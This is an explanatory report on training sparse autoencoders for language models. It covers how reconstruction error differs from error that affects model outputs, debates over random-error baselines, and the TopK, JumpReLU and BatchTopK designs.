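# Training sparse autoencoders to reduce the reconstruction error that affects model outputs

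## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out, and how its effect on the model is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute internally, train SAEs in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic, a grammatical form or a language. The sum never matches the original state exactly. When researchers substitute it for that state and run the remaining layers, the model's predictions get worse, so the model was using at least part of what the SAE left out. Since 2024, several groups have tried to shrink that part by changing how they train SAEs. Their results need careful evaluation because "error" has two meanings here, and a method can lower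 one while raising the other.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector, written x below. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many SAE experiments still use, x has 768 entries. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

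Single entries of x are hard to interpret, because one entry tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction, and gets away with it because only a few are active on any one token. If that is right, the thing to look for is a large dictionary of directions and a sparse recipe for combining them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard construction, which dates from 2023. Up to small differences in how papers place the biases, it has two steps:

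h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dh + a

The encoder (the top line) multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a bias b and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). The result, h, is a much longer vector than x and is mostly zeros. Each entry of h is one latent's activation on the token. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its latent's direction, a column of D, then sums the results and adds a bias a to get the reconstruction, x̂. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for the learned direction and reserves "feature" for the concept that the model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that every latent corresponds to such a concept.

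The dictionaries are large. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) used SAEs with 46,080 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Training adjusts W, b, D and a to make this loss small over many activations:

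loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a coefficient λ that the researcher picks; a higher λ gives a sparser h. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but a count has no useful gradient, so they penalize the sum instead. This penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it lowers the activations of latents that should fire strongly. Later activation functions avoid this problem. The columns of D must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could make h tiny and D huge, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

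An SAE trained only to reconstruct x at its own layer is a local SAE. Its reconstruction error means little without its L0, since more active latents nearly always improve reconstruction. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, recommends comparing designs at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200. Even so, an SAE could reconstruct perfectly at low L0 and explain nothing. Both *SAEBench* and Gao and colleagues describe the degenerate limit of an infinitely wide dictionary, which could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token by keeping a separate latent for each possible activation.

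### Error in the activation and error in the output

The reconstruction error is the vector e = x − x̂, the difference between an activation x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂. Researchers who trace circuits through SAE latents have to include this error as a separate "error node" that nobody can interpret. The average squared length of e is the mean squared error (MSE). Because activations differ in scale between layers and models, papers usually normalize the MSE. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the MSE divided by the variance of the activations, which is the MSE of always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0.2 means that the SAE accounts for 80% of the variance.

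Scores from different papers may not be comparable even if they look alike. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar release for Llama-3.1-8B, reports an "explained variance" that divides the error by the squared length of x instead of by the variance around the mean. This gives a much higher score when the average activation is far from zero. Suppose the average activation has squared length 9 and the variance around it is 1. An MSE of 0.2 is then 20% of the variance but only about 2% of the squared length, so the same SAE can score 80% or 98%.

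All of these measures are computed at the SAE's own layer. Researchers measure the functional error, the part of e that changes what the model does, by replacing x with x̂ during a forward pass, running the remaining layers, and comparing the predictions with those of the original model. Two comparisons are common. Here, p is the model's original probability distribution over the next token, and q is the distribution after the substitution.

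The output KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is the sum of p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The cross-entropy (CE) loss increase uses only the token that actually came next in the text. It is log p(true) − log q(true), averaged over a large body of text. Both are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

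If the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the SAE swaps the last two probabilities, the output KL is about 0.04 nats whichever token comes next. The CE change depends on the next token: it is zero for the first, a rise of about 0.41 for the second, and a fall of about 0.41 for the third. If real text followed the model's own probabilities, the CE changes would average out to exactly the KL. Real text doesn't quite follow them, so the average CE change can differ from the KL. KL registers every departure from the original model, including those that improve the prediction, whereas increases and decreases in CE can cancel. KL is therefore the better measure of whether an SAE is faithful to the model, though CE can be compared with the model's original loss.

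GPT-2 small has a CE loss of 3.139 on Braun and colleagues' evaluation text. One of their local SAEs, at layer 6 with about 69 latents active per token, raised this loss by 0.145.

### Why errors of equal size can do unequal damage

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block (the other main component of a layer), and the residual stream. FVU was roughly comparable at all three, but the CE loss increase was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because one block's output is only a small addition to the residual stream, so even a large relative error in it is a small error for the rest of the network, while an error in the residual stream itself affects everything downstream.

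The same thing happens between directions within one vector, and here there is a formula. It takes three steps.

An error e in the activation x at some layer changes the model's final hidden vector by about Je. J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of the final vector changes with each entry of x.

The output KL is never negative and is zero when nothing changes, so its slope there is zero and it grows roughly quadratically for small changes to the final vector. The model scores each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for that token. The quadratic term is determined by a matrix C, the covariance of these token vectors under the model's current prediction. When the model is almost certain of the next token, C is close to zero and small errors barely affect the output.

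Putting the two together gives

output KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe, with F = JᵀCJ.

F measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction of the activation. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for small changes. The paper derives it for steering, which means deliberately adding a vector to an activation to alter the model's behaviour. An SAE's error also adds a vector to the activation, though unintentionally, so the formula applies to small SAE errors too.

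We can compare two errors in a two-dimensional activation with F = diag(4, 0.01), where the output is sensitive to changes in the first direction and barely sensitive to changes in the second.

| Error e | Squared size | eᵀFe | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The two errors have the same MSE, but their output KL differs by a factor of 400. If the formula held for an error of length 2, that error in the insensitive direction would increase the output KL no more than an error of length 0.1 in the sensitive direction. Training on MSE doesn't favor accepting a larger error in the insensitive direction to reduce the error in the sensitive one. It trains the SAE to use its few active latents wherever they remove the most squared distance.

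In real models, sensitivity varies more across directions than it does in the example. Wang and colleagues computed the matrix exactly for GPT-2 small and found that its eigenvalues, which measure sensitivity along each eigenvector, fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective number of directions that matter was between 2% and 17% of the 768, depending on the layer. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared the formula's predictions with measured output KL in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, across 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Those perturbations were deliberately small, though. An SAE's error may well be too large for a quadratic approximation, and it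 affects every token at once, so errors on earlier tokens also reach later predictions through attention. The formula explains why MSE and functional error can differ, but it doesn't replace measuring functional error.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, call this an "objective-metric mismatch" because the training loss measures distance in one geometry while the model's predictions depend on distance in another. They don't measure the mismatch; their experiments concern a different limit on SAEs, the curvature of the set that activations lie on. They also note that F depends on the activation, through both J and the current prediction. This rules out the simple fix of rescaling the coordinates of x once and training on MSE as before.

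Braun and colleagues' main argument against MSE training is the mismatch between MSE and the effect on the model's outputs. They concede that this mismatch would do no harm if the model's activations used a small, finite set of true features, because the SAE would find them all, important or not. They worry that there is no such set, since larger dictionaries keep splitting latents into narrower ones, and that an SAE with limited capacity may use much of it on distinctions the model ignores. Gao and colleagues, however, found that MSE follows a clean power law with both output KL and CE loss increase when L0 is fixed and only dictionary size varies. Within one family of SAEs, then, a lower MSE is a fair sign of a lower functional error. The trend broke when they changed the number of active latents at test time, and it isn't guaranteed to hold across training methods, which is the comparison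 that matters for new designs.

### How "loss recovered" flatters

Many papers report neither KL nor the raw CE increase, but a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with SAE − CE original) / (CE ablated − CE original)

"Ablated" means that x is all zeros. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the layer ablated is 12. The score is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, but the loss has still risen by 1 nat. On (geometric) average, the model now assigns the true next token a little over a third of the probability it did before. Its perplexity has risen from about 7 to about 20, which means its uncertainty has gone from that of a choice among 7 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 20.

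The percentage looks better than it should because of its denominator. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If ablation raised the loss to 22 instead of 12, the same SAE would score 95%. The percentage is therefore a poor basis for comparing layers or models, and readers can't work out the absolute increase in loss from it unless a paper also reports the two reference losses.

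When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the model scored 98.2% on this measure, yet its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer the compute figure, which is easier to grasp but requires a scaling curve for the model in question, and outside researchers seldom have one. The practical compromise is to report the increase in CE loss, in nats, next to the original loss.

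### Tests of the latents themselves

Low error doesn't make latents meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs reported only reconstruction at a given sparsity, and after scoring more than 200 SAEs they concluded that gains there do not reliably carry over to use. Six of their tests recur in work on functional error:

- Sparse probing picks the latent (or the few latents) that best separates texts with a known concept from texts without it, trains a simple classifier on it, and reports the accuracy.
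- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent from examples, then checks how well the description predicts where the latent fires on other text.
- Absorption measures how often a general latent, say for "starts with S", stays silent because a more specific latent has taken over its job; lower is better.
- RAVEL swaps latent values between two entities and checks that one attribute changes (Paris is now in Japan) while others stay put (people there still speak French).
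- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has mixed up two attributes, such as profession and gender, zeroes the latents for the unwanted one, and measures how far the classifier recovers.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents tied to one class and measures whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the classifiers for other classes.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the suite, leaving out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure, and advises against using SCR and TPP at all. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE would score better than a finished one. The other tests remain usable but are noisier than the field had assumed. Chanin ran them repeatedly on one unchanged SAE and found that two single runs of sparse probing with one latent must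 differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful; for automated interpretability, the threshold was 0.016. No test distinguished between SAEs as clearly as plain MSE, whose own relevance is in doubt. As a result, the tests often can't detect small differences in feature quality between two training methods.

### Where error can move

If a new training method lowers the output KL, it may have removed the error that showed up there or moved it to one of four places.

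The error can move to the SAE's own layer. An SAE trained only to produce a correct output does not have to reconstruct x accurately, so the local MSE may rise. If the output is insensitive to the added error, the predictions do not get worse. Braun and colleagues consider it a benefit that an SAE can drop information that does not affect the output, but this is a drawback for someone who wants to know everything x contains.

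Reconstruction error can move to later layers. With the SAE in place, the model might reach nearly the same prediction through intermediate activations unlike the original ones. Output KL cannot detect this, but downstream reconstruction can, because it compares the activations at each later layer with and without the SAE.

Training to reduce the error that affects model outputs can also lower feature quality. The latents may support the model's predictions better but correspond less well to anything a person would recognise. The evidence on this is mostly SAEBench scores, which are noisy.

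Instead of improving the SAE, one can train low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the language model's weights, to compensate for the SAE's errors. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that this shrinks the CE gap with modest compute, but that many interpretability researchers want to study the original model, which the adapters change.

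## Does SAE error damage predictions more than random error of the same size?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, found that SAE errors in GPT-2 small damaged the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as random errors of the same length. His result made this damage a research problem separate from lowering the MSE. Within months, other researchers traced much of the difference to his choice of random errors.

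### Gurnee's substitution test

The SAEs came from Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), which provides a local SAE with about 25,000 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. Bloom trained them with an L1 penalty. For each activation x, Gurnee's test had three steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction x̂ and its distance from the original, ε = ‖x − x̂‖.
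2. Pick a direction at random and move a distance ε from x along it. This gives a control point that is exactly as far from x as the reconstruction is.
3. Measure the output KL and the CE loss increase with x̂ in place of x, and then with the control point in place of x.

Gurnee tested the two substitutions on 2 million tokens of text (16,000 sequences of 128 tokens), one layer at a time and on every token in the sequence. The reconstruction did more damage than the control point at every layer, so MSE is not a sufficient guide to damage. The reconstruction's average KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the control point, and its loss increase was about 2 to 4 times as large. The whole distribution of KL values was shifted upward, so a few outliers can't account for the higher averages.

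The damage comes from the direction of the SAE's reconstruction rather than from shrinkage. An L1 penalty makes reconstructions shorter than the activations they replace, so Gurnee tested length and direction separately. When he shortened the activation x to the length of its reconstruction x̂ and kept its direction, the output KL was almost zero. Stretching x̂ to the length of x did not lower its high KL, which rose slightly.

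Another possible explanation was that an SAE makes similar errors on neighbouring tokens, which add up over a sequence, while random errors are independent. Gurnee replaced only the 32nd token's activation and measured the effect on the predictions at that token and later ones. The KL was lower overall, but the SAE still did more than twice as much damage as the random point at that token and, at all layers except the last, at the next token too.

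He also tried SAEs trained on attention outputs and found a much smaller ratio, between 0.9 and 1.7. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' later finding that errors in one block's output damage predictions less than errors in the residual stream.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that reducing MSE further might not make them more faithful. However, a large gap between the damage from SAE error and random error needn't mean that the SAE has learned the wrong directions. If its decoder directions were exactly the ones the model uses and only the latent activations were slightly off, the whole error would lie along directions that matter and would do more harm than a random vector of the same size. Almost every reconstruction should then be much worse than random. But when Gurnee compared individual reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random points each, many did about as much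 damage as the average random point, and many others did far more.

### Why a random vector does so little

Gurnee's control directions were isotropic, meaning every direction in the activation space was equally likely. Later layers use the residual stream largely by taking dot products with particular directions, and in 768 dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any one of them. The cosine is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. A random error of length 10 therefore changes a given dot product by about 0.36, whereas an error of the same length along that direction changes it by 10.

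The sensitivity matrix F from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. Averaged over all directions, an isotropic error of length ε puts an equal share of its squared length into each of the d dimensions, so for small errors

average output KL ≈ ½ ε² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / d.

Suppose the output is equally sensitive to 50 of the 768 directions and unaffected by the rest. An isotropic error has 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 directions. An error of the same length that lies entirely within them would do about 15 times as much damage. An SAE's error would need only 14% to 29% of its squared length in those directions to reach Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5.

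An SAE's error is unlikely to damage predictions less than isotropic random error of the same size. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Because the reconstruction x̂ approximates the activations, its error will probably lie mostly along the directions in which they vary. If the model's later computation also depends mainly on those directions, the SAE's error will do more harm than isotropic error, even if the SAE has no special flaw. Gurnee listed this as a possible explanation for his results, since much of the length of his control vectors might lie along dimensions that the model doesn't use.

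### Random directions that resemble real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) pushed activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small along different directions and recorded how far they could push before the predictions changed. Isotropic random directions had much less effect than random directions drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. Directions towards another real activation, taken from unrelated text, had even more effect. They didn't test SAE errors, but their result suggests that isotropic noise is a poor control.

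Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the replacement. A step of size α from x towards another activation x₁ gives (1 − α)x + αx₁, so it also erases part of x. Erasing what is already there turned out to be especially damaging, and an SAE's error doesn't necessarily do that. They therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂, and added it to x at the required length. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a sum of features too:

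x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and dᵢ is its direction. They built one version from real activations and another from random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. The two had nearly the same effect on the output, so most of Heimersheim and Mendel's extra effect for real activations had probably come from erasing x. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post that lowers his confidence in that part of it.

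Lee and Heimersheim used these baselines to rerun Gurnee's test on about 2 million tokens with Bloom's SAEs. Like Gurnee, they found that the reconstructions did much more damage than isotropic errors of the same length. The damage from the new baseline errors was much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, where they also tested the local SAEs of Braun and colleagues at several values of L0, the reconstructions and the covariance-matched errors had nearly the same average KL. The match varied considerably at other layers. In a forum post on the same experiments (2024), Daniel Lee leaves open whether this variation comes from the baseline, the SAEs or oddities of some layers in GPT-2 small.

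The paper's abstract describes SAE errors as "no longer pathologically high", which is fair for layer 6 but less accurate for the other layers. Some later accounts go further. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) says the effect "disappears" under the new baseline. It credits both studies with this finding, although only Lee and Heimersheim tested SAE errors. The measurements support the weaker claim that most of the excess goes away and the remainder depends on the layer.

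Lee and Heimersheim's random errors match the covariance of activations, not of SAE errors, so SAE errors could do the same damage as this baseline and still be unusually damaging for their size. Random errors matched to the covariance of SAE errors would be a fairer control and would settle this. Training on MSE removes the largest and most common components first, so the leftover error may be spread more evenly across directions than the activations are. If so, the fairer control would do less damage than Lee and Heimersheim's, and SAE errors would again do more damage than random errors of the same size.

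Another experiment on GPT-2 suggests that reconstructions are fairly normal inputs for the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the output changed fastest. This happened around step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was a random vector. The small delay for reconstructions was systematic, which suggests that reconstructions lose some information. The experiment didn't measure the damage from replacing an activation with its own reconstruction.

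### The cost that remains

Comparing an SAE's error with a more realistic random error can change the ratio between their effects, but it doesn't improve the SAE. For example, if a reconstruction raises the loss by 0.15 nats and an isotropic error of the same length raises it by 0.05, the ratio is 3. If a realistic random error also raises the loss by 0.15 nats, the ratio falls to 1, but the reconstruction still raises the loss by the same amount as before.

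Bloom measured how much the SAEs that Gurnee tested raise the model's loss. The original model's loss is about 3.3, and each row below is for one SAE inserted on its own.

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | CE loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 |

At the last layer, the loss increase of about 0.27 nats means that the model gives the true next token, on geometric average, roughly three quarters of the probability it gave before. The table also shows that variance explained is a poor predictor of differences in loss between layers. The SAE at layer 3 leaves 3% of the variance unexplained and the one at layer 9 leaves 8%, yet the SAE at layer 3 increases the loss slightly more.

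The direction of the error still matters under the improved baseline. Lee and Heimersheim rescaled the error vectors of local SAEs to a range of lengths and found that, at equal length, the errors of sparser SAEs did more damage. Lowering L0 therefore seems to do harm both by making the error longer and by turning it towards directions to which the output is more sensitive.

Matching the damage from realistic random noise is also a low standard, because it gives no evidence that training on MSE keeps errors out of the directions the model relies on. A training method that could identify those directions should do better than chance. The case for training on the output therefore requires only that some errors of a given size do less damage than others, not that SAE errors are unusually harmful. End-to-end SAEs already show this, since they have large errors but low output KL, although Lee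 and Heimersheim found that the individual latents of end-to-end SAEs don't affect the output more strongly than those of local SAEs.

### Evidence from newer SAEs

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Gurnee's comparison on the larger models and newer SAE designs of 2025 and 2026. His ratios and the reply to them are based on GPT-2 small and on SAEs from early 2024, most trained with an L1 penalty.

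Gurnee had proposed that researchers report the KL of an equally distant random point as a standard reference. SAEBench uses a different one. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) sets out, its KL score is

KL score = 1 − (KL with SAE) / (KL with the activation set to zero).

The benchmark's score has the same weakness as loss recovered. If zeroing the activation gives a KL of 10 nats, the SAE gives 0.3, and a random point at the same distance gives 0.1, then the SAE scores 97% even though its KL is three times that of the random point. The scores therefore can't show whether the gap has closed.

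Recent work confirms that an error's size does not always predict its effect on the model. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable component of the activations before training SAEs on the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but raised the model's loss less when substituted at several layers at once. A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), reports that at fixed sparsity, SAEs in the middle layers of larger models explained a larger share of the variance because the activations varied more, but the loss after substitution was worse. This result is informal and not presented as a general scaling law. However, Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error in newer SAEs both raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size. None of the three studies compares SAE error with random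 error, so they are evidence about whether MSE is a good guide to damage, but not about whether SAE error does more damage than random error of the same size.

### How faithful a reconstruction should be

Gurnee preferred KL to loss recovered because he wanted a reconstruction to preserve the probability of every token, not just the correct one. It isn't obvious that an SAE should have to do this. If inserting the SAE makes the correct token much less likely, the SAE has probably missed something worth explaining. If it only changes how the model ranks a few implausible tokens, the difference may be noise that an explanation can leave out. KL partly allows for this because it weights each token by the probability the original model gave it. When a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its term in the sum is only 0.0007 nats. But KL can't distinguish noise from behaviour worth explaining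 among the likelier tokens. This is another reason to want a good random baseline, which would indicate how much KL to expect from meaningless disturbances.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) takes the objection much further. Its SAEs discard the part of the activation that doesn't help predict the next token. With 64 active latents, their KL was 495 in the paper's units and their normalized MSE was 0.24, compared with 109 and 0.13 for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Yet the model's loss on the true token was lower with these SAEs than without them. The paper attributes the higher KL to the SAEs sharpening the model's predictions rather than to worse reconstruction.

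An SAE can improve the model's predictions and still misrepresent the model. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right answer 0.2, and inserting the SAE swaps the two. The loss on the right answer falls by 1.25 nats, while the output KL is 0.63. This change may be welcome to a researcher who wants to know which information in an activation is useful for predicting text, but it removes the mistake that someone trying to find out why the model gets the answer wrong needs to study. The lower average loss also doesn't show that sharpening accounts for all of the extra KL, since an SAE can raise the probability of the true token and distort the others at the same time.

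## TopK and JumpReLU activations

Most of the SAEs in the experiments above were trained with an L1 penalty, which makes them sparse but also lowers the activations of the latents that stay active. In mid-2024, two groups replaced the penalty with rules that determine which latents are active and leave their values unchanged. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on each token, and JumpReLU keeps every latent above a learned threshold. At the same L0, both reconstruct activations better than L1-trained SAEs and usually raise the model's loss less. But both still minimize MSE without using the model's output, so nothing in their training steers the remaining error away from the directions that matter to the output.

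### Why an L1 penalty shrinks latents

For each latent, the encoder computes a number called the pre-activation, z, and the activation function turns z into the latent's activation, h. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the directions of the other latents, and that h = z would reconstruct its part of the activation exactly. With an L1 coefficient of 0.8, this latent adds the following to the loss:

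(z − h)² + 0.8h

Lowering h slightly from z barely raises the squared error, because its slope is zero at h = z, while the penalty falls at a steady rate of 0.8. The loss therefore keeps falling until the two slopes are equal, at 2(z − h) = 0.8, so h = z − 0.4. If z is below 0.4, the best value of h is zero. With a penalty coefficient of λ, every active latent ends up λ/2 too small, an effect called shrinkage.

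Here is what three activation functions do to the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.2):

| Activation function | Latent activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, trained with an L1 coefficient of 0.8 | (2.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.52 |
| TopK with k = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.20 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.20 |

All three use two latents, but shrinkage accounts for 0.32 of the first SAE's squared error of 0.52.

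*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, explains that a ReLU can't easily avoid this because it has only one adjustable number, the bias, to control both whether a latent is active and how strongly. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive on tokens where its feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias enough to silence the latent on those tokens also lowers its activation by the same amount on tokens where the feature is present. With a smaller shift, the latent keeps its proper size but fires weakly where it shouldn't, which raises L0.

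Shrinkage also changes the proportions between latents. In the example, the stronger latent loses 13% of its value and the weaker one loses 33%, so stretching the whole reconstruction can't fully undo the shrinkage. In Gurnee's length test, stretching the reconstructions didn't reduce the damage. This rules out the loss of overall length as the main cause, but not the change in proportions.

Gao and colleagues tested for this distortion by fixing the set of latents that an SAE's encoder activated, then searching for the activation values that minimized the MSE with the same decoder. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and raised values about as often as they lowered them. Correcting the values reduced both the MSE and the model's CE loss in both designs, but it closed only part of the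 gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest of TopK's advantage must come from its decoder directions or its choice of active latents.

### TopK

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models. In this report's notation, their encoder and loss are

h = TopK(W(x − a))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so the loss doesn't need a sparsity term. Researchers can set L0 directly instead of training several SAEs with different values of λ to reach the L0 they want, and they can compare two SAEs at exactly the same L0.

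Large dictionaries have a problem that the new activation function doesn't solve. Some latents stop firing at some point in training, and since a latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction, it tends to stay dead. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died, which made the MSE substantially worse. They used two countermeasures. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which works as follows:

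1. Mark a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the highest pre-activations (typically 512 of them) and decode them into a prediction ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, with a small weight of about 1/32.

The dead latents therefore get a gradient that pushes them towards reconstructing whatever the live latents miss. AuxK adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in the largest SAE, which had 16 million. Like the main reconstruction loss, AuxK is a squared distance at the same layer, so it trains dead latents to reconstruct the largest missing components rather than the ones the model uses most.

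At a fixed dictionary size on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs had lower MSE at a given L0 than ReLU SAEs and about the same MSE as Gated SAEs, an earlier solution to shrinkage. A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent, one to decide whether the latent is active and the other to set its value. At a fixed L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

### The error that larger dictionaries don't remove

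If TopK SAEs improve steadily with size, a big enough dictionary might make the error negligible. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 until they converged and fitted a formula for the normalized MSE, which is the same quantity as FVU. With n latents in the dictionary and k active on each token, it is

MSE = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

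The left-hand term falls as the dictionary grows. The other is constant in n, so no increase in dictionary size reduces it. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected to need a constant term, but it substantially improved the fit. The formula gives these values:

| Active latents, k | 131,072 latents | 16 million latents | No limit on latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

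With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary lowers the left-hand term by about 11%. At 16 million latents, the constant term makes up two thirds of the predicted error. Allowing four times as many active latents lowers the constant term only from 0.20 to 0.18. The formula is only a fit, and Gao and colleagues restrict it to values of k far below the dimension of the activation, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that dimension. The column for unlimited dictionaries extrapolates far beyond any SAE they trained.

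They suggest that the activations may contain structure other than sparse features, or unstructured noise, which would be much harder for an SAE to model. The formula is consistent with both explanations, but they have different consequences for functional error. An MSE floor made of noise that doesn't affect the model's outputs would do little harm to predictions. But if the power law linking MSE to output KL at a fixed L0 held down to the floor, the KL would also level off above zero.

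Inserting the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 greatly increased the model's loss, but some of that increase may have come from unfinished training rather than from a limit on what TopK SAEs can do, because training the SAE to convergence would have taken too much compute. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same MSE at a fixed k, and that error falls more slowly for these models as the dictionary grows.

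### BatchTopK

TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however complicated the activation is. If the third pre-activation in the earlier example rises from 0.4 to 0.9, TopK with k = 2 still drops it, and the squared error rises to 0.85. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keeps it, so three latents are active and the squared error is 0.04. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed number was probably not the best choice and that constraining the average number of active latents would be better.

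In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number of active latents vary between tokens by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, with pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) and (2.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0). TopK keeps two latents on each token, for a total squared error of 0.86. BatchTopK keeps 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9 on the first token and 2.0 on the second. The average L0 is still 2, but the total squared error falls to 0.14.

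In BatchTopK training, a latent's activation on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward for anyone using the SAE. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches. The resulting SAE is a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold. Training is otherwise the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary loss.

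Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the beginning-of-text marker, whose activation contains little information. On both models, BatchTopK generally had lower MSE than TopK at equal L0 and raised the CE loss less. The researchers didn't test whether BatchTopK latents were as interpretable as TopK latents, but expected them to be because the designs are so similar.

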